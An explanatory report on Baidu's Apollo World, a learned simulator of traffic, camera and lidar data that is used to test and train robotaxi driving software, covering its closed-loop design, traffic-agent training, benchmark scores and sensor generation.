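# Apollo World, Baidu's world model for training and testing robotaxis

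## What Baidu announced in November 2026

Apollo World is a learned simulator of road traffic. Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, built it to test the software that drives its robotaxis. Baidu says it also built the simulator to train that software. AI models control the simulated pedestrians and other cars, and generate the camera and laser data that the driving software would receive on a real street. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving unit, first showed the system on 3 November 2026 at its AI Day in Shenzhen.

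Wang Liang, chief architect of Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group, and Yang Ze, who leads its world-model team, presented Apollo World. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reported that Baidu said it already uses the system to test and validate Apollo Go, its robotaxi service, as the service enters more markets. *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (Reuters, 2026) instead reported that Baidu said it was already using the system to train the fleet.

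Testing evaluates software that engineers have already built, while training changes the software, so a flaw in the simulator can affect how the car drives. Baidu seems to intend Apollo World for both. 东方财富网's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026), a Securities Times report on the financial portal Eastmoney, gives testing and validation as the current use, and also describes a virtual training environment in which AI Driver, Baidu's driving software, is the "student". The testing claim is better attested, because it appears across the Chinese and English reports in nearly the same words.

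Six days before the launch, TechNode's *Baidu reportedly developing world model as autonomous-driving ambitions expand* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that Baidu was developing a world model. Baidu had not yet disclosed what the model was for or whether it was related to Apollo Go.

### One pass through the loop

Apollo Go's cars work at Level 4 of driving automation, so they need no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. They sense the street with cameras and lidar. Camera images show colour and fine detail but capture distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, which lacks most of that detail. Lucia reported that, when asked about this at the event, Wang said the model fuses the two kinds of data, and Yang said that together they carry more information than vision alone.

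Baidu is now moving AI Driver to an end-to-end design, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a driving path or a set of control commands. For most of the past decade, developers split this work among separate modules. One detected the objects around the car, another predicted where they would go, and a third planned a path, with hand-written rules for awkward cases.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its past and an action. An ordinary video generator can continue a street scene convincingly without any information about what the taxi does next, so it is useless for judging the taxi's driving. Companies still use the term loosely, and Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) lists video generators and explorable 3D scenes among the products now called world models. At the Shenzhen event, Baidu proposed five criteria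 for a world model, two of them compulsory: the past must determine the future, and the simulated world must respond to actions from outside. Wang said a world model should be an "examiner" of safety rather than a painter of videos.

Apollo World runs as a closed loop, a test in which the driver's action changes the world and the changed world is what the driver sees next. 机器之心's *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026), an article by the technology outlet Synced, sets out the sequence. Take a simulated robotaxi that is coming up to a pedestrian at the kerb:

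1. Apollo World generates the camera images and the lidar points that the taxi's sensors would return at that instant.
2. AI Driver processes them as it would on a real road and outputs an action, for example gentle braking.
3. The braking command goes back into Apollo World, which works out the next state of the street. The taxi is now slower. The pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross, and the car behind has to brake too.
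4. Apollo World generates new images and new lidar points from the changed street, and the cycle starts again.

Each pass covers a fraction of a second. Wang said that safety decisions in driving have to be made within 1/30 of a second. If each simulator pass covers the same interval, which is a guess, a twenty-minute ride takes 36,000 passes, each starting from the result of the one before.

Baidu says that Apollo World simulates whole taxi trips, so twenty minutes is a realistic length for a simulation. 网易's *百度无人车搞出“黑客帝国”！世界模型实时推演全局，跑一天抵三年* (2026), an article by the outlet QbitAI on the portal NetEase, describes a demonstration in which several virtual taxis left the same point for different destinations, in settings that included Shenzhen's Binhai Avenue and the area around Hong Kong's airport. A real ride of twenty or thirty minutes can pass through dozens of junctions, and a choice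 at one affects the traffic that the car meets later. Yang said that the system emphasizes complete tasks, whereas a conventional test might cover a single lane change or crossing.

### The fleet behind it

Baidu presented Apollo World as the product of a large working taxi service. Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026) reports that Apollo Go, whose Chinese name is Luobo Kuaipao, operates in 28 cities and has completed more than 23 million trips. Its cars have driven more than 350 million km in autonomous mode, including more than 240 million km with no driver. A safety operator was presumably on board for the other 110 million km or so.

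These totals were already somewhat out of date on the day. Baidu (2026) published its third-quarter results on 16 November, and *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of them by a reporter at the Chinese outlet DoNews, puts the service in 30 cities by October and past 390 million km by the end of that month. The cars drove about 34 million km in the third quarter, so the gap of 40 million km between the two totals suggests that the Shenzhen speakers were using figures from around July. The difference doesn't affect the argument for the simulator, but the later figures, which also come from Baidu, are the better ones to quote for the size of the fleet.

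Apollo Go's end-to-end software has driven "over a million" kilometres with no one at the wheel, according to the Securities Times report on 东方财富网. That is about 0.4 per cent of the fleet's 240 million driverless kilometres. The comparison is rough because both figures are minimums, but older software almost certainly drove nearly all of that distance. 网易 reports that the new architecture is in service on some cars in China and is gradually replacing the earlier approach. The fleet's long record is good evidence that Baidu has plenty of recorded traffic to learn from, but weak evidence about the safety of the software that Apollo World is meant to test.

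The new software also has to work in more kinds of places. Mainland operations are now entirely driverless, Lucia reported, and Baidu runs paid driverless rides in Dubai and is testing or expanding in London, Switzerland, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi and South Korea. Hong Kong was Apollo Go's first market where cars drive on the left. Wei Shuai's DoNews column *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026) notes that the test routes on Hong Kong's airport island include roundabouts and junctions where the car must give way, and that traffic layout and driving habits there differ from those on the mainland.

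### The "impossible triangle"

Wang opened the talk by admitting that driverless taxis do not yet really operate at scale. Wang attributed this to an "impossible triangle" of safety, driving skill and scale, three goals that developers have not managed to reach together. Reporters described these goals differently. Gasgoo listed absolute safety, a human-like driving experience, and coverage of every kind of scenario across different cities. 机器之心 listed safety, intelligence and scale, defining intelligence as the car's ability to read the intentions of the people around it and respond sensibly.

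These goals conflict. A car that brakes whenever it is unsure how something will move will rarely hit anything, but it will leave its passengers stuck at busy junctions. A car that merges assertively drives more like a person, but someone has to check that it does so safely. Passing that check in Wuhan may be little evidence that the car is safe in Dubai.

It is less clear why having all three is so hard, and the coverage contains two different explanations. Wang blamed the modular software of the past decade, in which errors in perception, prediction or planning pass from one module to the next and hand-written rules cannot keep up with the variety of situations on the street. If Wang is right, the solution is an end-to-end network, and a simulator can at most help build one. Wei's column in DoNews instead emphasizes the difficulty of proving that a car is ready. Extra kilometres on real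 roads do not guarantee that the car will meet the rare dangerous events it needs to handle, and a new round of large-scale testing in each city takes time and money. Cheaper testing would help directly with this problem, whatever the software's architecture.

A point Wang made about the new software connects the two answers. Lucia reported Wang as saying that end-to-end models are less predictable, and that virtual testing helps catch their problems before Baidu deploys them at scale. In a modular system, an engineer can check the output of each stage and see, for example, that the car recognised a cyclist but misjudged the cyclist's speed. A single network has far fewer intermediate outputs to check, so engineers have to rely more on observing its behaviour in a great many situations. The switch to end-to-end software, which was supposed to loosen the triangle, therefore also increases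 the amount of testing Baidu needs. This is probably the best argument for Apollo World, but it depends on the simulated situations being good enough to expose the faults.

Testing on real roads is slow. Yang said that each iteration of the model takes an average of more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety operator in the car, and that Baidu releases a version to passengers only if it completes that distance without a dangerous situation. In 网易's example, a test car covers about 150 km a day. At that pace, a hundred cars need about 47 days to test one version. New cities and larger service areas require more validation, according to Gasgoo.

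Some of the situations that matter most will not turn up in road testing. Wang's examples included a child who darts across the road, a pedestrian who falls over in the car's blind spot, and an arguing couple who suddenly lie down in it. At 50 km/h a car travels almost half a metre in 1/30 of a second, so there is little room for a slow or confused response. Engineers can't schedule such events on a public road and shouldn't stage them with real people, but in a simulator they can produce them on demand and repeat them with small changes.

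The launch also comes as automakers race to cut the cost of developing autonomous vehicles, according to Reuters. Chinese robotaxi companies have mostly kept the cost of foreign expansion down by supplying the technology while local partners own the cars. But Frank McCleary, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, told Reuters that the companies "still have the capex of training models" as well as the cost of vehicles. He also said that the speed of a launch depends on how well the technology can adapt to a new environment. Baidu hopes to move that adaptation into simulation. Morgan Stanley has estimated that China could have a million robotaxis by 2035.

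Testing in simulation still costs money. It replaces some cars, fuel and safety operators with computing, and a model that generates camera and lidar data in real time needs a lot of it. Baidu says the system can produce up to 100,000 km of driving a day, but the savings can't be calculated without knowing what those kilometres cost.

### From replayed drives to ADFM

Developers of self-driving cars have used simulation for more than a decade. The usual method is log replay, in which a car records a real drive and engineers play the recording back to each new version of the software. The scenes are authentic, and because every version faces the same ones, engineers can compare results directly.

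Replaying a recording is a poor test when the new version drives differently from the old one. Wang objected that the other road users in a recording keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Gasgoo gives the example of an improved system that changes lanes one second earlier than the car that made the recording. Real drivers nearby would adjust, but the recorded ones carry on as before, perhaps straight through the space that the test car now occupies, which makes the test result meaningless. The more an update changes the driving, the less a replayed scene can show about it. Some simulators make the other cars respond by moving them according to preset rules, but 机器之心 points out that such rules can't easily cover the variety of behaviour on open roads.

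Apollo World is Baidu's attempt to simulate traffic that is as varied as real traffic and also responds to the robotaxi. Its software predecessor was the Apollo Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM), which Baidu announced in May 2024. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. *Baidu's Apollo Launches World's First Foundation Model Supporting L4 Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2024) reported the launch in Wuhan, where Baidu integrated ADFM into its sixth generation of robotaxis. ADFM ran in the car and drove it, while Apollo World runs in the data centre and simulates the traffic.

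Baidu's technology has changed more since 2024 than its aim, which is still to enter new cities quickly and cheaply. Wang Yunpeng, the head of Baidu's intelligent driving business, said in 2024 that ADFM would let the company start driverless service in a new city within six months. Apollo Go had given about 6 million rides by then, compared with more than 23 million by the Shenzhen event. The price of a robotaxi had fallen to around 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), and Baidu expected the service to break even by the end of 2024 and make a profit in 2025. The bottleneck has since shifted to testing the driving system, whereas in 2024 Baidu emphasised improving that system and making the car cheaper.

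### What Baidu has not disclosed

The public description of Apollo World is thin for a system with a safety role. The launch reports by Lucia, Reuters, Gasgoo and 东方财富网 cite no technical paper and give no model size, code or benchmark results. *百度首次披露Apollo World具身世界模型* (可杨, 2026), a short same-day report for the newspaper National Business Daily, doesn't include these either. None of the five points to a press page or technical document from Baidu. Baidu may have published more elsewhere, but public knowledge of the system comes largely from what two Baidu engineers said on stage. The DoNews summary of the third-quarter results, by 杨, covers Apollo Go's progress city by city but does not mention Apollo World.

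Baidu said it trained Apollo World on more than 1 billion "high-value frames", the only figure it gave about how it built the model. The amount of driving this represents depends on what counts as a frame. At ten images a second from one camera, a billion frames come to about 28,000 hours. If the car has ten cameras and Baidu counts each image separately, they come to under 3,000 hours. Baidu also did not explain what makes a frame high-value, so it is unclear whether the selection favours near-collisions, busy junctions, or something else.

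Reports also differ over whether Apollo World is the first system of its kind. Wei's column in DoNews calls it the first agent-driven multimodal world model for physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car or a robot. The claim may well have come from Baidu, but the column doesn't attribute it to the company or quote anyone there. The news reports say only that Baidu disclosed the model for the first time. In Chinese the two phrases differ by a single character (首个, "the first one", and 首次, "the first time"), so a writer could easily have confused them. No independent comparison supports the column's claim.

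Two gaps matter most. Baidu has not said how much road testing Apollo World replaces, so it is unknown whether the 700,000 km per version has shrunk since the company began using it. The launch reports also don't compare the same software's rate of braking errors or near-collisions in Apollo World with its rate on the street. Baidu is well placed to make that comparison, because it has the simulator, the cars and hundreds of millions of kilometres of recorded driving.

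## How the simulated cars and pedestrians react

In Gasgoo's example of the early lane change, suppose the taxi merges 6 m ahead of a car travelling 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) faster. In the recording, the lane was still empty at that moment, so the driver behind held a steady speed. Log replay makes the car hold that same speed, so it closes the 6 m gap in 2 seconds and hits the taxi from behind.

A real driver would brake, and wouldn't have to brake hard. Losing a speed advantage of 3 m/s within 6 m takes a deceleration of 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75 m/s². At that rate the gap closes after four seconds, just as the speeds match, so braking slightly harder avoids contact. At 1 m/s² the car stops gaining after three seconds, with 1.5 m to spare. A driver who takes a second to react has only 3 m left and needs 1.5 m/s², which is still no more than ordinary braking for a red light. The replay test counts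 a crash against the new software for a merge that would at worst have annoyed other drivers.

*Apollo World: Building Driveable Worlds at Scale* (Baidu World Model Team, 2026) indicates how common such false crashes are. The launch coverage did not cite this technical report, which gives many details that Baidu left out on stage. The team tested the driving software from Apollo Go's cars in ordinary recorded scenes. The software finished 92.32 per cent of them without a collision when the traffic was replayed, and 98.94 per cent when the traffic reacted. A taxi that hit something in one ordinary scene out of thirteen could not stay in service, so most of the replay collisions were presumably artefacts of the method.

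### Traffic that follows rules

The older remedy is to move the other cars by formula. Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the best-known one, the Intelligent Driver Model, in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap d to the car in front, and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (D / d)²]

D = d₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

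v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, a is the strongest acceleration the driver uses, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. D is the gap the driver wants, which is the sum of a minimum distance d₀, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra margin when the car is catching up with the one ahead. On an empty road, the last term of the first formula is zero and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the actual gap falls below D, the last term dominates and the car brakes.

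A follower that uses this formula does respond to the early merge, but it brakes far too hard. At its preferred speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum distance of 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s², all fairly typical settings, its desired gap is about 43 m. The actual gap is 6 m, so the formula gives a deceleration of about 51 m/s², more than five times the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what tyres can deliver. A simulator would have to cap the figure, and the car would then make an emergency stop where a person would have eased off for a few seconds and let the gap grow again.

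The formula also covers only the relationship between a car and the car ahead of it. It has no term for a cyclist who drifts out to pass a parked van, or for a driver in the next lane deciding whether to let the taxi in. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large sim-to-real gap to both replay and simple rule models. This gap is the difference between how a driving system behaves in simulation and on the road.

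### The traffic agents in Apollo World

In Apollo World, the simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians are traffic agents that choose their own actions instead of replaying recordings or following formulas. 机器之心 describes one of Baidu's demonstrations, in which the taxi approaches a ramp to an elevated road. A car beside the taxi can merge if the taxi takes the ramp, but may stop and wait if the taxi stays on the surface road.

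The driving software sends steering, throttle and brake signals, and a model of the vehicle's mechanics turns these into movement. A single neural network then predicts what everyone else does next. Baidu's technical report writes this as a probability:

P(sₜ₊₁ | recent states, g, m, aₜ)

The network predicts sₜ₊₁, the state of all the agents at the next step, from their recent states, their goals g, a map m that shows the obstacles, and the taxi's current action aₜ, which has no equivalent in replay.

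An agent's state includes its position, speed, heading, acceleration and size, and details such as whether it is reversing. Its goal is a target position and heading, with no arrival time. A pedestrian whose goal is on the far kerb can therefore cross now, wait for the taxi to pass, or hesitate. The network selects each response from a vocabulary of 2,048 short movements. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians have separate vocabularies, which Baidu extracted from recorded drives. The team sampled common and uncommon kinds of movement separately so that the vocabularies would include the rarer ones.

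As the taxi travels, a second network adds new traffic, for example from side roads or from behind a parked lorry. It has learned from recorded traffic where road users tend to be, given the roads and the other road users already present. Its output is mostly plausible, but Baidu reports that about 2.3 per cent of the generated vehicles overlap another road user when they appear, and between 3 and 4 per cent of the moving ones face the wrong way in their lane. Unless something filters out these errors, they, rather than realistic traffic, will cause some of the taxi's difficulties in the simulation.

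Engineers can make the traffic denser by requesting more agents from the second network, and they can make the agents more aggressive or more conservative. By default, each agent takes the movement to which the network assigns the highest probability, so its response is predictable. For more variety, the system samples from several probable movements and adjusts their probabilities. One setting favours faster speeds and sharper manoeuvres, and another favours movements that bring the agent closer to hitting the taxi. Waymo also lets engineers control other road users in its own simulator.

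Before each update, Apollo World checks each agent's predicted response for collisions, departures from the road, stalling and similar faults. When a response fails, a conventional planner takes over that agent and computes a safe, smooth path until the network's predictions pass again. The traffic AI Driver meets is therefore a mixture of learned behaviour and corrections based on hand-chosen rules. The team can switch the planner off to measure the network alone, and says it did so for its published evaluation of the agents.

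### Learning to behave like recorded traffic

Baidu's method closely follows published research that treats traffic rather like text. A language model predicts the next word from the words so far, and these systems predict the next movement from the movements so far. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, write the probability of a whole run, given the starting state S₀ and the map C, as a product of single steps:

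P(S₁, …, Sₙ | S₀, C) = π(S₁ | S₀, C) × π(S₂ | S₀, S₁, C) × … × π(Sₙ | S₀, …, Sₙ₋₁, C)

Here π is the trained network. To simulate traffic, the program draws S₁ from the first factor, feeds it back in, draws S₂, and so on. Each factor is a product over the individual agents, so within a step each agent's movement is drawn independently of the others', and two cars can start into the same gap at once. They can correct this only at the next step. Ahmadi and colleagues concede that the half-second movements in their system may make agents slower to respond in fast-changing traffic. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 m in that time.

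Waymo's *Sim Agents*, which describes a public research contest, also requires entrants to separate the step for the automated car from the step for everyone else. In principle, the same simulated traffic can then work with new releases of the driving software. A simulator for testing needs this property because if the traffic model depended on how one version drives, each update would bring back a milder form of the replay problem. Baidu gets a similar separation by feeding in the taxi's action from outside.

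The network is first trained to imitate recorded drives. Given a moment from a drive, it assigns a probability to every movement in its vocabulary, and the penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the movement that actually followed. Baidu used about 712 million ordinary frames and 504 million frames chosen for their interactions, such as merges and roundabouts. Together they are probably the "more than 1 billion high-value frames" from the launch. If so, a frame is a snapshot of traffic, not a single camera image, and at ten frames a second the two sets would hold up to 34,000 hours of driving.

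A network trained only by imitation always continues from a real past during training, but in simulation it continues from its own output, so small errors can build up. Suppose a simulated car drifts 20 cm towards the kerb. Few human drivers in the recordings were in that position, so the next prediction is a little worse, and the car may drift further.

Closed-loop fine-tuning addresses this by training the network on situations that its own predictions lead to. In the version that Pei and colleagues adopted from earlier work, the program selects the movement closest to the recorded path from the most probable ones at each step, and uses it as the new training target. The network learns to return towards sensible driving after a small error. Baidu also feeds predicted states back into the network, and penalises the distance between the resulting paths and the recorded ones.

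The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different actions and receives a score for the results. This lets developers directly penalise outcomes that imitation does not. In Baidu's scheme, a collision with another agent or a hard boundary carries a weight of −10, passing too close −2, and travelling slower than the recorded agent −0.15. Smaller penalties for leaving the recorded path, together with continued imitation, are meant to keep the behaviour humanlike.

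On Baidu's ordinary test scenes, this stage cut the agents' collision rate from 1.51 to 0.60 per cent and raised the share that reached their goals from 81.4 to 83.4 per cent. Their average distance from the recorded path over four seconds grew slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 m, so they behaved a little less like the people they were copying. This trade-off between safety and realism is common in this research.

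### Scores on the Waymo benchmark

Most groups measure their agents on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. An entrant receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. The challenge scores these versions by comparing them with what really happened. To score a car's speed at a given instant, for example, the program sorts the 32 simulated speeds into bins and calculates the share in the same bin as the real speed. If 16 are in that bin, the real speed gets a likelihood of 0.5.

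The program repeats this for ten features and takes each feature's geometric mean over agents and time steps. The realism score is a weighted sum of those means. Collisions and leaving the road count for a quarter each, and speed, acceleration, distances to other objects and to the road edge, time to collision and red-light violations share the remaining half. The maximum is 1, but a perfect simulator would score below that, because real traffic could have gone several ways and the recording holds only one.

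The 2025 scores below come from Pei and colleagues, except for the top two rows, which come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

| System | Approach | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Every agent keeps its speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| CNeVA | Controllable agents, no closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.7145 |
| SMART | Next-movement prediction | 0.7814 |
| CLSFT | SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.7846 |
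| SMART-R1 | Closed-loop fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7858 |

SMART-R1, built by Pei and colleagues, led the 2025 leaderboard when they submitted it. Its reinforcement stage used the realism score as the reward, encouraging runs that scored above 0.77 and discouraging those below. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open. Ahmadi and colleagues reported a realism score of 0.7867 for their RLFTSim this year. That doesn't quite make it the new leader, because they gave every system in their comparison full marks for obeying traffic lights, to include entries from before Waymo scored this. The runner-up scored 0.7861 on the same basis.

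Learned agents are far better than cars that just keep going. But a year of work on learned agents has changed the score only in the third decimal place. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that faults in the metric may partly explain this levelling off, and the collision figures below support this.

Baidu reports a score of 0.7502, calculated with Waymo's formula on Baidu's own recordings. Some streets and sensors make scenes easier to predict than others, so the score does not show whether Baidu's agents are better or worse than those in the table.

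### Drift and collisions

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, assessed every moving agent, whereas the Waymo score concentrates on selected ones. In the recordings, 0.56 per cent of agents appeared to collide with something. Real crashes are much rarer, so most of these are probably errors in the boxes that mark each vehicle. The figure was 3.13 per cent when SMART controlled the agents and 3.41 per cent with a closed-loop fine-tuned model. About 15 per cent of the nine-second simulated scenes had at least one collision, compared with 5.2 per cent of the recorded ones.

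Part of the cause is how companies collect the data. A recording shows only what the sensor-carrying car could see. If a driver two cars ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a bus, the data contain the braking but not the reason for it. A network trained on many such cases learns that cars sometimes stop for no reason, and its agents then do the same in the simulator. Baidu's recordings come from its own cars, so they must have the same blind spots.

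The faults also became more frequent as a run went on. Wang and colleagues reduced them by training a second network to recognise bad behaviour. To train it, they ran the simulator from real starting points and labelled the results using rules about safety and traffic law. The network then lowered the probability of suspect movements before an agent made them. At nine seconds, the rate of abnormal behaviour was about 24 per cent lower than in the original model.

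A twenty-minute virtual ride in Apollo World is 150 times as long as an eight-second run in Waymo's contest, and Baidu's own accuracy figures cover only four seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk that simulated cars will behave unrealistically, because most are near the taxi only briefly before others replace them, and the fallback planner catches the worst errors. A queue of cars that follows the taxi for several minutes would be a harder test, and an eight-second benchmark can't predict the result.

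The correction by Wang and colleagues reduced collisions by 31 per cent and traffic violations by a similar amount, but it also lowered the realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7189. The researchers argue that the metric rewards agents for matching the recordings even where the recordings are misleading. That is a fair point, but the agents also kept larger distances from each other than real traffic does, so they probably did become somewhat less realistic.

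*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared SMART with agents that learn by driving among copies of themselves. SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, had the highest realism score, at 0.755 versus about 0.725 for the best self-play agents, but it collided more and completed fewer of its tasks. A high realism score is therefore weak evidence that simulated traffic will behave sensibly when the taxi does something new, which is the main requirement for testing.

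### Agents that give way too easily

A simulated driver who crashes without cause makes the taxi look worse than it is. If simulated drivers yield too readily, the taxi looks safer than it is, and this error is harder to notice because there is no crash. For example, if the taxi pulls out too late but the oncoming car always brakes in time, the test records no problem.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) presents a benchmark that surrounds a driving system with agents that have different driving styles. One cautious agent stopped at the entrance to an intersection to let crossing traffic pass and stayed there for the entire run. In the same situation, the expert agent drove straight across. Another cautious agent reversed to make room for an aggressive driver turning across its path.

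One of Baidu's showcase scenes looks similar. A two-wheeler emerges in front of the taxi, the taxi slows almost to a halt, and the rider backs up. Real riders sometimes back up, and the taxi did brake, so the scene doesn't prove a fault. Whether it is one depends largely on how often riders in the recordings do the same.

The same doubt applies to Baidu's most impressive result. The team assembled safety-critical scenes from recorded traffic conflicts. The driving software collided in every scene with replayed traffic, but avoided a collision in 93.68 per cent of them with reacting agents. Baidu calls these collisions "repaired". The pass rate counts two kinds of scene as successes. In some, the original collision was surely an artefact, like the early merge. In others, the software may have made a real mistake and the agent may have prevented the collision, perhaps by braking sooner or harder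 than a distracted human would.

Baidu's training gives some reason to suspect the second. The reinforcement stage cut collisions between agents and the taxi by almost four fifths, from 0.32 to 0.07 per cent, a steeper fall than for collisions overall. It also penalises a collision far more heavily than hanging back, although the small penalty for hanging back can keep adding up for a long time if an agent is slow. Baidu could resolve much of this uncertainty by comparing how hard its agents brake in these conflicts with how hard the recorded drivers braked in similar ones, and by counting how often the agent, rather than the taxi, avoided the collision.

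### Realistic or difficult

Making the agents more aggressive is the obvious way to correct their excessive courtesy, but it lowers their realism score because the benchmark rewards resemblance to recorded traffic, in which reckless drivers are rare. It is less clear how much controllability reduces realism in general. CNeVA's agents, which engineers can steer towards chosen kinds of behaviour, score about 0.07 below SMART-R1. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* attributes most of that gap to collisions and leaving the road. This is consistent with errors accumulating in a system without closed-loop fine-tuning, so controllability itself may account for only a small part of the gap.

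Ahmadi and colleagues trained agents to head for a given destination, which cut the share that missed it from 16.6 to 9.2 per cent and lowered realism only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. But the destinations were the places where the real road users had ended up, which made the task easy. The test doesn't show whether the same method could make a driver do something different, such as cut off a taxi.

In Baidu's own tests, agents on the most aggressive setting collided with the taxi more than seven times as often as those on the most conservative. In recorded scenes with dense interactions, the collision rate was 2.1 per cent on the most conservative setting, 3.8 per cent on the default and 15.6 per cent on the most aggressive. Baidu ran this comparison offline, so the taxi probably kept to its recorded path and could not swerve or brake. The figures therefore describe the agents and are not a crash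 rate for AI Driver.

The aggressive setting is useful for finding faults, as long as someone checks whether a careful driver could have avoided each crash. Estimating how often the taxi would crash in a particular city requires agents that are about as aggressive as the drivers there. Baidu has not published a method for choosing that level of aggression.

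## How camera and lidar data are generated frame by frame

The network that moves the simulated traffic outputs positions, speeds and headings, but AI Driver cannot use them directly. In a modular system, engineers can bypass perception and give the planner a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 18 m ahead walking left at 1.2 m/s. An end-to-end network takes camera images and lidar points as input, so it cannot use such a list.

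A list of road users also makes the test too easy, because everyone in it is fully visible and exactly located. A real pedestrian may be half hidden behind a van or wearing dark clothes against a low sun, and many of the mistakes that engineers want to find arise in such conditions. The list probably also omits brake lights and a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which an end-to-end network may have learned to rely on.

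Raw sensor data take up far more numbers than a description of the traffic. Describing fifty road users with ten numbers each takes 500 numbers per time step. *UniDriveDreamer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates six camera images of 432 by 768 pixels. Even at this resolution, which is low for a car, the images hold about 6 million colour values. A coarse lidar scan adds 33,000 distances. Apollo World has to produce such data for every instant of a ride, and the data must match the traffic it has just computed.

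### The generator Baidu described

机器之心 reports that Apollo World uses a causal autoregressive multimodal generator. Autoregressive generation means producing each new frame from the frames already produced. "Causal" means that nothing later in time can influence a frame, and "multimodal" that the model produces more than one kind of sensor data. One step of such a generator is a probability:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ, aₜ, cₜ₊₁)

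Here x is a full set of camera images and lidar points, aₜ is the taxi's latest action, and c is the layout of the street, meaning the map and the positions of all road users. As with the traffic agents, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a whole ride. The layout term is an inference from the outlet's account, in which the traffic changes first and the new images and points follow, and from published generators, which receive the layout in this way.

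Sia (2026), in *Baidu Unveils Apollo World*, reports that Baidu contrasts this with piecing a scene together from visual fragments.

The "more than 1 billion high-value frames" are probably the traffic snapshots that trained the agents, so they are weak evidence of how much sensor data the generator was trained on. Raw images take up far more storage than positions, and Baidu may have trained the sensor generator on a different, much smaller set. Academic models train on very little data; the public nuScenes dataset has 700 training scenes of about 20 seconds each, or just under four hours in total. At an assumed ten frames a second, Baidu's billion frames would be about 27,800 hours. If Apollo Go's cars averaged 25 km/h, they would have needed about 14 million hours to cover 350 million km. Baidu would then have kept about one hour in 500, which fits the label "high-value".

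### One frame at a time or a whole clip

UniDriveDreamer comes from researchers at GigaAI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker BYD. *LandV* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival model from the carmaker Li Auto and two Chinese universities. Both models generate camera and lidar data together, in clips of 17 frames at 12 frames a second, or about 1.4 seconds.

These models start from random noise and refine it. In training, the program mixes a real clip z₁ with noise z₀ in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

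z = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the real clip. To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps in the predicted direction. It refines all the frames together, so a car's position in the twelfth frame can correct its position in the third, which helps keep the motion smooth.

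A closed loop can't work that way, because the program needs the layout of every frame in advance, including the taxi's own path. If AI Driver brakes at the fourth frame, the remaining thirteen already exist and show the taxi still going. Joining short clips only reduces the problem, because a braking command wouldn't take effect until the next clip, up to 1.3 seconds later. At 50 km/h, the taxi covers 18 m in that time.

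Compression adds a less obvious delay. Zhao and colleagues use a video compressor that packs four consecutive frames into one block of data. A frame-by-frame generator that worked on these blocks would produce four frames at a time, so at 12 frames a second the taxi could influence the picture only every third of a second. A driving simulator needs a compressor with a finer time step, which means more data per second.

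### Making the two sensors agree

The images and the lidar points must show each object in the same place. If the lidar data lag the images by a tenth of a second, a car crossing at 50 km/h appears in two places 1.4 m apart. Properly calibrated real sensors rarely produce such a mismatch, so if AI Driver responded poorly to it, that would not be evidence of poor driving.

To generate both kinds of data with similar tools, researchers turn a lidar scan into a range map. This is a picture in which each row is one laser beam, each column is a direction around the car, and each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. A distance r, a direction θ and a beam angle φ above the horizontal give back the 3D point:

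x = r cos φ cos θ,  y = r cos φ sin θ,  z = r sin φ

Both research models use maps of 32 rows and 1,024 columns. At 50 m, neighbouring columns are about 31 cm apart, so a pedestrian half a metre wide fills only one or two columns. A robotaxi's lidar probably has much finer resolution, but a distant person still appears as only a few points, and a small error can erase the person from the data.

UniDriveDreamer processes camera and lidar data in one shared network. Separate compressors first encode the camera images and the lidar range maps. The program then shifts and scales the lidar codes so that their average and spread match those of the camera codes, because the network started out as a video model and works better with values similar to those it was trained on. The network can then use every part of the lidar scan when generating any part of the images, and vice versa.

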